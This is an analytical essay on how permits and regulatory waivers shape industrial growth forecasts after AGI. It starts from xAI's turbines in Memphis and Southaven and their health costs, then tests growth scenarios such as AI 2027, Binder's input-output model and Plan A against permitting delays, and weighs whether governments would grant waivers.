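In Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi, xAI, now part of SpaceX, has powered data centers with gas turbines that had no air permits. Its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, had 35 turbines. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that xAI applied for permits for only 15 of them, months after the site had opened. Thermal images taken in April 2025 showed 33 giving off heat. The county approved permits for the 15 that July.

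Evidence of pollution from Colossus 1 is mixed. TIME asked researchers at the University of Tennessee to study satellite data on nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs. They found that average levels in the area had risen by 3% since June 2024, while peak levels around the site had risen by 79%. But peaks depend heavily on the weather. Modeling based on the company's emissions figures suggested that fine particles would increase by only about 1%, though the area already exceeded the national limit for them.

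Southaven has far more turbines, which supply Colossus 2, about a mile away across the state line. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in the civil rights organization's lawsuit against xAI, gives the dates. On July 25, 2025, xAI told Mississippi's environmental agency about its plans. Four days later, the agency replied that the turbines were exempt because they would sit on trailers and stay for less than 12 months. Crews had installed 18 by the end of August, and all 18 were powering the data center by November.

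Meanwhile, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech applied for a permit to build a permanent plant with 41 turbines, and the state issued it on March 11, 2026. If xAI had waited for a permit before installing anything, and then built at the same pace, the first 18 turbines would have started about seven months later than they did.

Since March, xAI has mainly used the exemption to get around a different delay, a backlog in turbine orders, by running dirtier temporary turbines. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) attributes delays to some of the permanent turbines to supply problems. By July, the company had 69 temporary turbines on site. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

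Satellite data give strong evidence that xAI's turbines polluted the air nearby. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that nitrogen dioxide around the turbines was about 50% higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of the previous two years. None of 656 US urban locations had a more unusual increase. The pollution spread downwind and grew as xAI added turbines, and the researchers ruled out two nearby power plants as the cause.

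Estimates of the site's nitrogen oxide emissions differ by a factor of four. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 870 kilograms an hour after February, about 19 times what the permanent plant's permit would allow. Qiang and colleagues added up the expected emissions of each turbine and got 216 kilograms an hour, over four times the permitted rate. Their figure is consistent with the amount of gas the site was due to receive. Gauld and colleagues scaled up their satellite readings by 78% because the same method gave low results at power plants with known emissions, but even their unadjusted figure is more than twice Qiang and colleagues' estimate.

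Qiang and colleagues estimate that, at an emissions rate of 216 kilograms an hour, the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Using a newer study of how fine particles affect health would raise the estimate to about 8.5 deaths. Both figures exclude ozone, childhood asthma and the particles the turbines emit directly. If the higher emissions estimate is correct and deaths rise in proportion, the estimate of 4.4 deaths a year would rise to about 18. These estimates come from a statistical model, so nobody can identify the individual victims.

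Turbines without SCR produced about 98% of the nitrogen oxides, so the missing equipment accounts for nearly all of this harm. Qiang and colleagues calculate that installing SCR on a new turbine would, over 30 years, prevent damage worth about one and a half times what SCR costs. Over a single temporary stay, SCR would cost more than the damage it prevented. A regulator who looks at each stay separately could therefore reject a control that is worth having over the turbine's life.

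Mississippi and a federal court disagree about whether the turbines needed permits. In its July order, the state says xAI hasn't violated state permitting rules and sets dates for removing the turbines, the last in July 2027. The order lets 13 of the turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) stay beyond 12 months. Under this schedule, 44 turbines without SCR could still be running in early December 2026. In Rozier (2026), *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, xAI says it is removing the temporary turbines rapidly as permanent power becomes available and spending millions of dollars on noise reduction.

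On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi. She ruled that the turbines don't qualify for the mobile-source exemption and that the state's opinion didn't bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year could cost xAI about $45 million.

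The Justice Department has tried to stop the case, citing national security. The Dispute Index (2026), in *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit*, reports that Judge Brown let the department join the lawsuit but not end it. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department then filed a claim asking the court to declare that it has the power to end the suit. The court has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties. It also postponed an August hearing on whether to shut down the turbines while the case continues, according to the investment platform Webull.

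The research firm Capstone told Latitude Media that a victory for xAI could give other data center developers a quick way to install their own gas power (*Can Musk and DOJ win a shortcut for behind-the-meter data center power*).

### When waiting does the harm

Delay can also kill people, particularly when it keeps a dirtier plant running. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine particles from US coal plants killed about 1,600 people in 2020. Those plants produced about 770 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, so there were about two deaths per terawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt wind farm produces roughly three terawatt-hours a year. If its approval takes an extra year and coal plants supply the missing power, about six people would die at that rate. Gas plants would cause far fewer deaths.

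Closing clean plants has a similar effect. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because fossil fuel plants ran more. In Japan, electricity prices rose after the government shut down reactors following the 2011 Fukushima accident. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating in cold weather, causing about 1,280 deaths over the next few years in the cities studied. Both cases show that a safety decision can cause deaths by removing a source of clean or cheap power, though neither involved a slow permit.

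This argument does little to justify the turbines without pollution controls in Southaven. According to Qiang and colleagues, they emit about 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.18 for the power plants that would normally meet extra demand on the regional grid. Turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) emit 0.04.

### How much accident risk a waiver can justify

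A calculation can compare the value of speed with the harm. Suppose a waiver lets a plant open 12 months early and each month is worth $50 million, for a total of $600 million. The waiver is certain to cause two deaths, valued at $13 million each, and three years of pollution that costs $30 million a year, for a total of $116 million. The waiver also makes a major accident more likely. The accident would cost $1 billion, plus $900 million for stopping the plant for 18 months.

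If *B* is the value of the time saved, *H* the certain harm and *A* the cost of an accident, the waiver does more harm than good once the added accident risk exceeds

*p* = (*B* − *H*) / *A*

Here, *p* is 484 / 1,900, or about 25%. Few safeguards reduce the risk of a major accident by that much, so most waivers would be worthwhile on these numbers, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

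| Change to the example | Value of time saved, $ million | Added accident risk at which the waiver breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 25% |
| The accident costs $10 billion, plus the stoppage | 600 | 4.4% |
| The waiver saves only three months | 150 | 1.8% |
| Each month is worth $10 million | 120 | 0.3% |
| The waiver saves no time | 0 | The waiver loses even without an accident |

The last row is realistic for a plant that is also waiting for a transformer, and its neighbors still get the pollution.

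The case for the exemption also depends on what the alternative was. If xAI could only have waited, the exemption looks worthwhile, because the seven months gained would be worth $350 million at $50 million a month, far more than the estimated $49 million a year in health damage. But xAI could have built almost as quickly, with very little of the pollution, if it could have obtained enough turbines with SCR.

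### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation adds up gains and losses that go to different people. If the company kept the whole $600 million and had to pay only for the stoppage after an accident, it would expect to gain at any added accident risk below 67%, even though society as a whole loses when the added risk is above 25%. Making the company pay for the other harm would remove that gap, but only if victims can prove what caused their injuries and the company can afford to pay.

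Mississippi granted the exemption for the turbines in Southaven, but Qiang and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of the deaths happen outside the state. About 116,000 people live where nitrogen dioxide rose most, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. Of these residents, 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor is about 25 kilometers from the turbines, so without satellite data the neighbors would have had trouble proving that pollution had increased.

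Some damage can't be undone, and a temporary waiver may last much longer than planned. Hanford's single-walled tanks were also meant to be temporary. If the pollution in the example continues for ten years instead of three, the break-even risk falls from 25% to 14%. If it continues for 20 years, the certain harm is greater than the value of the time saved.

Risks also grow when many sites copy one design. Suppose 1,000 plants receive the same waiver, and each has an added accident risk of 1%. Considered separately, each waiver looks excellent, with an average net gain of $465 million. But if the accidents are independent, there will be about ten of them, and the chance of at least one is

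1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰

which is over 99.99%. If the first accident leads regulators to shut every plant for 18 months, the stoppage costs $900 billion. The waivers would have gained only $484 billion before any accidents, so the program as a whole loses money. To break even, the added risk at each plant would have to be below about 0.08%, or one in 1,300. Such a shutdown is plausible, since Japan eventually stopped all its reactors after Fukushima.

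A flaw shared by every plant could be worse. If there is a 1% chance that the design fails everywhere, the expected number of accidents is still ten, but if it does fail, all 1,000 accidents would happen together. Hospitals and emergency crews could cope much better with ten accidents in different years. Builders could reduce this risk by using several designs, or by running the first few plants for a year before copying them, although waiting a year would use up the 12 months the waiver saved.

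## Testing a scenario: which speed-ups need a waiver

A scenario in which a thousand identical plants open within a few years has to assume something about the rules those plants face, even if the assumption is unstated. An analyst can find it by listing what each claim with a date requires of machines and materials, and then what it requires of governments. If a claim requires an official to waive a rule, it depends on a political decision, even if the engineering is sound.

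Four works are worth testing because they give growth rates. *AI 2027* and the Forethought note by Davidson and Hadshar both arrive at a doubling time of about a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar figure from official statistics on US industry. The fourth is Plan A, a scenario in which governments deliberately limit how many robots companies can make. AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, presents it in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction.

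| Claim | Physical assumption | Institutional assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: a million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Superintelligent AI converts old factories and designs better ones | Governments waive "red tape" inside special zones |
| Forethought: the number of robots doubles in about a year | Ambitious factories take less than a year to build | Approvals don't lengthen the build |
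| Binder: physical output doubles roughly every year | Robots replace all labor, using 2017 production methods | Permits and other approvals take no time |
| Plan A: US output grows by over 80% a year from 2033 | Robot makers could grow faster than the limit allows | Governments enforce the limit, and other approvals keep up |

### The zones in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up their zones in 2028 to speed a military buildup. They first convert existing factories to make robots, much as countries converted car plants to make tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. The robots then help build better factories. Rules still apply outside the zones, and new medicines go through the US drug regulator at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed".

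Converting an existing car plant avoids many approvals because the plant already has its land, zoning and grid connection. Its owner might need only a revised air permit, so the first robots in the scenario are fairly plausible even without a waiver.

A million robots a month is much harder. If they were all humanoids, making them would take about 24 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 24 times the current supply of reducers, by Denain and Rivière's figures. They think suppliers could increase output 10 to 30 times, but only by the end of 2030. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert one plant. Even if governments waived every rule, meeting the 2028 date would require better engineering than anyone has shown so far.

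Suppose companies apply for 24 new plants in January 2028 under ordinary US rules, without the waiver. If each plant is a major source of air pollution, the permitting agency has a year to decide, and the company may first have to measure air quality for up to a year. Construction at close to the fastest physically possible speed takes another 22 to 35 weeks, so the plants would open between June 2029 and September 2030. The average four-year wait for grid power would delay them until 2032, unless the companies generated their own electricity or accepted power interruptions.

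### Forethought's fast factories

Forethought treats construction time as a small correction to its estimate from US capital data, arguing that a determined company can finish even a very ambitious factory within a year. At Tesla's Shanghai factory, the best-known example, officials approved the plans in stages so that crews could start early. A forecaster who treats such record times as normal is therefore assuming cooperative officials as well as fast physical construction.

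An earlier phase of Forethought's scenario depends much less on construction. Before robots replace manual workers, AI directs the workers, using phones or other sensors to watch the work and give advice. Forethought guesses that individual workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

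All three numbers are uncertain, but most of the gain would come from using existing factories better, so few new building permits would be needed. The factories might still need revised air permits, since these often limit a plant's emissions or operating hours. A factory that makes ten times as much could exceed those limits long before it runs out of workers.

### Binder's input-output model

Binder starts with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry holds.

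In the simplest case, an economy makes only machinery. Suppose $100 of machinery produces $150 of new machinery a year, of which $60 is used up as materials and $10 replaces machinery that wears out. That leaves $80 to add to the stock, so the stock can grow by 80% a year. In the full model, each industry also needs the right amount of steel, electricity and buildings from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

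Binder models an economy in which robots and computer chips, themselves made by that economy, replace human workers. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year with no new technology. An economy growing this fast would mostly make machinery, metals, energy and buildings. Binder doesn't convert the result into GDP, because such rapid growth would completely change the prices used to calculate GDP. If people consumed half the output and reinvested the rest, output would double every 20 months.

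Construction delays lengthen the model's doubling time only moderately. It is about 14 months with higher mining costs and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which corresponds to a building construction time of about a year.

A later version of the model allows production methods to change and reaches doubling times of four to eight months. It removes all regulatory and administrative time and assumes that robots build around the clock at the fastest demonstrated speeds. It also excludes order backlog, so a transformer takes the three months needed to make it rather than the years a customer now waits. Excluding backlog is reasonable for finding the long-run physical limit, when transformer factories would be multiplying too, but it describes the first few years poorly.

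Forethought's summary of a podcast interview with Binder nevertheless describes a result of roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". Binder's model can't show this, because it assumes that permits take no time. It does support the narrower claim that a regulation that raises costs, such as an expensive safety rule for robots, might make little difference. Binder finds that growth would not slow significantly even if robots and chips cost ten times as much.

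His essay also makes a weaker claim, that regulation "will undoubtedly slow deployment" but is unlikely to stop it everywhere. This is a political judgment and doesn't come from the input-output tables. A forum user who reposted the interview, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but says "very little about its likelihood".

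### Putting the delays back

A one-equation version of the model makes it easy to add regulatory delays:

*g* = *κ* · e^(−*gL*)

This is the equation used earlier for factories that sit idle awaiting approval. Here *g* is the economy's growth rate, and *κ* (kappa) is the rate at which its capital could produce more capital if every new machine were put to use immediately. *L* is the average time in years between spending resources on new capital and putting it to use, and e is about 2.718. Capital put to use today comes from resources spent *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller, and e^(−*gL*) is the economy's size then as a fraction of its size now. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by *g*.

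Binder's model gives a *κ* of about 0.8 a year if plants run far longer hours than they do now.

| *L*, years | Doubling time, years | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 29-fold |
| 1 | 1.4 | 12-fold |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.8-fold |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.3-fold |

The first row describes factories that take six months to build and open immediately. If rules keep finished factories idle for another two and three-quarter years, the third row applies instead. A waiver of those rules would then raise five-year growth from about fivefold to 29-fold without any engineering advance.

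Better technology helps less when the delay is long. Suppose AI doubles *κ* to 1.6. With a three-month delay, the doubling time falls from a year to seven months. With a three-year delay, it falls only from 2.2 years to 1.6, so removing the delay would speed growth more than doubling the productivity of capital. Forethought's note estimates that the growth rate will double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times, because robots will become cheaper to make. But with a long delay, halving their cost would raise the growth rate by much less than a factor of two.

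The equation can also test the "heavy regulation" claim. If "roughly annual" can mean up to 18 months, *L* has to stay below about 14 months. Construction takes three of those months, so regulation could keep new capital idle for up to about 11 months on average. The claim would hold for a six-month safety inspection but not for a finished factory that waits three years for grid power.

Delays slow growth even more at the beginning, because today's economy has too few of the machines that make other machines. Binder modeled this transition too, holding consumption at its current level. Energy production takes 2.4 years to double with no delay, 4.1 years with a half-year delay and 5.6 years with a one-year delay. In Binder's essay, electricity generation doubles in about four years, close to the half-year case. The relationship is roughly linear, so a two-year delay might stretch the first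 doubling to almost nine years.

### Waits that builders can plan around

The main objection to this arithmetic is that most permit waits come before a developer has spent much money. The developer uses its steel and robots on other projects until the permit arrives, so little capital sits idle and the wait hardly affects *L*.

How much this helps depends on the share of a project's cost that the developer has to spend before the wait. If that share is *s*, the wait is three years and construction adds a three-month average delay, the equation becomes

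*κ* = *g* · (*s* · e^(3.25*g*) + (1 − *s*) · e^(0.25*g*))

With *κ* still at 0.8, the doubling time is 12 months if the developer spends nothing before the permit arrives, 16 months if it has spent 10% of the money by then on land, design and equipment deposits, and 20 months if it has spent 30%. If the developer has to finish the whole factory first, the doubling time is 28 months. The same three-year rule can therefore slow growth slightly or severely, depending on when it applies.

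Some delays come late in a project. Tesla's factory near Berlin was nearly finished but still needed its final permit. A late delay is even more expensive for a data center that is complete except for its grid connection, because its chips lose value while they sit idle. A government could avoid most of that delay by making the decision earlier, without dropping any requirements.

Planning ahead doesn't work for the first factories, though. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and construction in the zones begins the next year. Nobody would have applied in 2025 for robot factories that AI designed in 2028. The first group of factories would wait the full three years, and every later group would also open three years behind the scenario. The economy could still double every year after that, but at any given date it would be an eighth of its size in the scenario.

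Developers also have to know what they want to build. The factory designs in *AI 2027* are "generations ahead" of human ones, and AI would presumably keep improving them. A permit that specifies each machine could be out of date by the time it is issued, but one that limits emissions and noise and leaves the design to the developer would remain useful for much longer.

### Reviewers have to keep pace

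Developers can keep the permit wait from delaying construction by applying early, but reviewers then have to handle many more applications. Suppose developers start 100 factories this year and the economy grows at the rate in the first row of the table. With a three-year wait, they have to apply now for the factories they will start in three years. That means about 760 applications a year, 7.6 times today's construction starts, with nearly 1,000 under review at once.

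That assumes every application leads to a factory. If factory developers were as speculative as US power plant developers, who build only about 13% of the capacity they request, they would file about 5,800 applications a year to build the same 760 factories.

The number of decisions also has to double every year. If an agency can approve only 100 factories a year, a country that starts with 100 could have at most 600 after five years, compared with 3,200 if the number doubled annually. The fixed limit allows the number to double in the first year, but not to keep growing exponentially. If the agency's capacity doubled every three years, the number of factories could eventually double only every three years too, however fast the robots worked.

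AI could do much of the extra reviewing, and a scenario with unlimited skilled labor should allow for that. Whether the agency could use AI this way depends partly on the law. If a human official has to read and sign every decision, the number of officials still limits how many factories can be approved. Changing that requirement could greatly increase approvals while keeping every pollution limit and safety test.

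An agency can also approve more factories per decision. It could review one standard design for use at many sites, or survey a whole region before developers apply. It would still have to add up the effects, since 50 factories that are harmless alone could together use up a river or make the air unhealthy.

### Permits that limit growth on purpose

Unlike the usual scenario, Plan A, published in July 2026, uses rules to slow growth deliberately. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it calls for a "verified slowdown" in AI by the United States and China, to allow more time for safety work and for governments to adapt. In the scenario, the slowdown delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

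The countries also confine AI-run industry to special economic zones to make monitoring easier. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, companies go to such zones to escape the rules. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favorable review, quotes the main terms. Production of robots and computing power can grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032, the United States is capped at 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

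A fourfold annual limit still allows robot production to double every six months. US output grows a little over 80% a year, doubling about every 14 months, which is similar to the scenarios without a cap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, give about 85% growth by 2032–33 and describe a limit of one doubling a year. The two limits may apply to different things. Either way, the cap evidently reflects a belief that an economy without one would grow even faster than Binder's basic model suggests.

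The permit price shows how restrictive the cap is. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labor worth $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. Adding a $200,000 permit extends that to about ten and a half months. Companies would still buy the robots, which is why permits could be so expensive. The reviewer thinks $200,000 is too low and expects growth of only 30 to 60% a year, even with restrictions that are probably weaker than the authors want.

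The cap limits throughput but adds little latency. A company that buys a permit can build its robot at once, so capital doesn't sit idle in a queue. The proceeds from permits fund a dividend to citizens. No engineering advance would let the zones exceed the cap. Only the governments that imposed it could lift it, so any growth above it would be due entirely to a waiver.

Plan A also depends on ordinary approvals moving quickly. If the number of robot factories quadrupled every year, a three-year permit wait would mean that developers had to apply now for 64 times as many factories as they are starting to build today. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan imagines a president who can rapidly reorganize private companies and infrastructure. In the United States, Congress, the courts, federal agencies and the states share that power,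 and states have particular influence over energy and construction. The plan therefore needs governments to regulate robots strictly while approving everything else unusually fast.

### What holds with the rules in force

| Claim | Result under today's US rules | What would restore the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes existing factories far more productive | Survives, up to the limits in their permits | Higher permit limits |
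| Robot output doubles about once a year at first | Survives, mainly through converted plants | Usually nothing |
| A million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Slips to between 2029 and 2032 | A waiver and better engineering |
| Energy production doubles in about four years | Slips to six years or more | Faster approvals and more equipment |
| The whole economy doubles every year | Slips to between 16 and 28 months, after a late start | Earlier decisions and enough reviewers |
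| Annual doubling continues for a decade | Fails if the number of approvals is fixed | Approvals that double every year |
| Robots double in days or weeks | Fails | A waiver and technology that doesn't exist yet |

The second row is better supported than the growth of a whole economy because the robot industry is tiny today. Denain and Rivière find that output of mature robot types would double every 10 to 16 months if it grew as fast as output of comparable products. Starting from about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, five doublings would bring production to roughly 500,000 a year, about the most that today's reducer supply allows. Manufacturers could probably reach that level with existing buildings and materials bought from the rest of the economy.

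A scenario's energy dates are the most likely to slip, because new power plants face permits, grid studies and equipment backlogs together. A typical US plant now takes about five years from its grid-connection request to operation. If a boom began tomorrow, most plants opening in the first four years would be ones whose developers had already requested a connection. Waiving environmental review would help few of these plants unless their developers could also get turbines and transformers.

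The range of 16 to 28 months for the whole economy assumes that projects wait three years with at least 10% of the money already spent, and that reviewers keep up. A country could get close to annual doubling without giving up any safeguards if its agencies made decisions before developers spent much and could handle twice as many cases each year. Most of that change is administrative, and officials could begin before AGI exists.

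The fastest growth in Forethought's note, in which the number of robots doubles in days or weeks, is incompatible with almost any case-by-case review. If the number of factories doubled every week, the industry would grow about 20-fold during a 30-day public comment period. To keep up that pace, builders would have to apply for about 20 times as many factories as they were starting that day.

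## Judging whether governments would grant the waiver

A scenario that depends on a waiver by 2028 needs a forecast of whether a government will grant one. Many people treat the waiver as close to certain once AI makes it valuable enough, usually because they think countries compete and another government will agree if one refuses.

### The competition argument

Binder bases his doubt that regulation could stop automation everywhere on an argument with four steps:

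1. Companies could build an automated economy almost anywhere.
2. A country that allowed it would be vastly richer within a few years.
3. Some government would therefore allow it, even if most refused.
4. The others would have to follow or fall behind.

Binder writes that "someone would say yes." If one US state bans the robots, the factories go to the state next door. If the United States refuses and China doesn't, China ends up with a far larger industrial base. If both refuse, they have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology for as long as the temptation lasts.

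The chance that at least one government grants the waiver depends on how many could grant it. If 20 countries could host an automated economy and each had an independent 10% chance of allowing it, the chance that at least one would allow it is 88%. With only three such countries, it is 27%. Governments also copy each other's policies, which makes it more likely that they all refuse.

The argument is also of little use for predicting dates. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when asking whether production will ever be automated, but a forecast of a million robots a month in 2028 is wrong if they arrive in 2031.

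### What a permissive country would need

People in some poorer countries are much keener on AI than Americans are. In a September poll of 34 countries for *The Economist*, nearly nine in ten people in Nigeria and Vietnam said AI would improve their lives (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). But Nigeria's grid delivers only about 5 gigawatts at its peak, as much as one of the compute zones Fist proposes. Vietnam would be a far better site because it has ports and electronics factories, though it would still have to import its most advanced chips.

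Even the largest economies depend on imports. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that no country can make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print chips. In the essay's hypothetical scenario, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third.

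Binder's growth rates come from the United States and other advanced economies, which already have most of the industries an automated economy needs. A small country would have to import much of its first generation of machinery, so its suppliers could slow it down by refusing to sell. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips. Such controls would probably weaken over time. Forethought thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from getting a few robots to take apart and copy, although copying a robot is much easier than copying the factory that makes its chips.

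### Whether rivals would have to follow

If one large country granted the waiver, a large rival could face intense pressure to follow. When output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AGI that keeps widening until rivals can no longer catch up.

A small country would put much less pressure on the others at first. If its industrial output started at 1% of US output and doubled every year, while US output grew by 3% a year, it would need nearly seven years to catch up. The US government could spend some of that time watching whether the robots caused accidents or unemployment before deciding.

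Governments could also agree to hold back, as they do in Plan A. At first, such an agreement might need to include only the few countries that make essential parts. Inspectors could find large factories fairly easily, since researchers already track data centers by satellite, but software that makes an existing factory more productive would be much harder to detect.

Nuclear power offers some evidence that restraint can spread without an agreement. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that US regulation made new reactors uneconomical at home and seems to have held back nuclear research worldwide, with other countries still building designs from before 1970. The last claim is too strong, at least for complete designs. US regulators first certified the reactor model used at Vogtle in 2006, and China had one running by 2018, five years before Vogtle did. The temptation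 to abandon restraint was also smaller, because a reactor offers a country far less than an economy that doubles every year.

The competition argument is therefore strongest for the United States and China, and much weaker as a claim that any willing country would suffice. It gives good reason to expect governments to relax the rules somewhat eventually, but little reason to expect a broad waiver in the first year.

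### Authoritarian governments

Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in rapid industrial growth. Such a regime could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance.

This is plausible because China's officials control land and approvals. Autocratic governments have also tended to favor heavy industry, which is mostly what an automated economy would build at first.

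But a government that can approve a thousand factories in a week can stop them just as quickly. A ruler who feared losing control of the robots, or of the company that made them, might ban the robots outright. A forecaster should therefore give an authoritarian country higher odds of both a very fast approval and a complete ban. Democracies can also move quickly when they feel threatened. Germany's parliament passed its gas terminal law within three months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

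### Slow institutions and a wary public

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to adopt it, and think each stage has its own speed limit. Safety is one reason for these limits. According to the magazine Prospect, they cite hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

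A waiver wouldn't remove these delays, because a hospital may not trust a tool even if the law allows it. This argument is weaker for a robot factory inside a fenced zone, where there are no patients or pedestrians and the owner can redesign the building to suit the machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the premise of most post-AGI scenarios. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. A forecaster convinced by them should mainly lower the odds that AGI arrives by 2027. They did not make their estimate of decades for a world where AGI already exists, so applying it there would be a mistake.

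Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say institutions need "serious reforms" and don't defend every existing rule. They criticize people who identify a bottleneck, such as slow clinical trials, without asking whether the trials could safely go faster.

Public opinion could make a waiver politically risky. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 US adults, of whom 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure, 63%, from February, so the September result isn't just a reaction to recent news.

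The public's priorities also fit poorly with the competition argument. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half said so of competing with China, the reason President Trump gives for opposing a slowdown.

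These surveys asked about AI in general, not about permits for factories, and people may feel differently when they know what a project will cost them. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a new data center in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the data center added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% at $50. A government that wanted to grant a waiver might therefore win some support by making companies pay for the extra power.

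Workers can also resist between elections. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. It also notes that Republican senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks. But strikes can only work while employers need the strikers. Binder warns that a fully automated state could ignore its citizens much as some oil-rich governments do, so opposition would probably have the most effect before the first robot factories open.

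Even people who take very fast growth seriously are unsure how hard governments would push back. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to such growth, including regulation, and found most unlikely to be decisive. It still listed the intensity of the regulatory response among the main reasons not to be highly confident that it would happen.

### Faster approvals without a waiver

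Agencies could also use AI to apply existing rules faster. In Los Angeles County, a pilot that began in July 2025, after the wildfires, uses AI software called eCheck to check building plans against local codes before a human reviews them. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *The Work Before the Work* reports that municipalities using eCheck have had 55% fewer review cycles and 81% fewer resubmissions. If a plan used to need four three-week rounds, a 55% cut would shorten its review from 12 weeks to between five and six. The software's users reported the 55% and 81% figures, and the time saved would be smaller if each round took longer.

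Environmental reviews are harder to speed up. OpenAI (2026) and a national laboratory tested AI agents on 102 tasks that involved drafting sections of environmental impact statements. The 19 experts in the test found that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of the drafting time. The test used GPT-5, and stronger models have since come out, so the saving is probably larger now.

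Even so, drafting is only part of a review. If drafting took six of the median 26 months, cutting that time by 15% would save less than a month, and instant drafting would still leave 20 months. OpenAI expects average approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall "from months to weeks", which can't happen for projects that still need seasonal wildlife surveys.

The agents also had all the relevant documents. In practice, a source may be missing or out of date, and OpenAI warns that a model may not flag this unless instructed to check. Such an error could give opponents grounds to sue. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) says the systems still need human oversight.

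The US government is spending modestly on such tools. Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026) reports a total of $14 million across three agencies and says the tools are designed not to use AI's full reasoning abilities. Emily Domenech, who runs the federal permitting council, still expects them to cut waiting times dramatically.

Applicants and objectors will have AI too. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has collected more than 140,000 past review documents and plans search tools to help companies and the public prepare permit paperwork. A neighbor opposing a project could use similar tools to quickly find an earlier review in which the same agency reached the opposite conclusion about the same river. Developers could also file many more speculative applications.

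The extra work could cancel out the agency's gain. Suppose reviewers receive 500 substantive comments on a project and spend two hours on each, or 1,000 hours in total. If AI helps objectors write ten times as many comments and lets reviewers answer each one in 20 minutes, the total rises to about 1,670 hours. An agency could answer similar comments together, but new and well-founded objections would still need a proper reply, and some would improve the project. There is little evidence yet on which side gains more, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that AI will shorten contested reviews as much as it shortens routine plan checks.

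### Stating a conditional forecast

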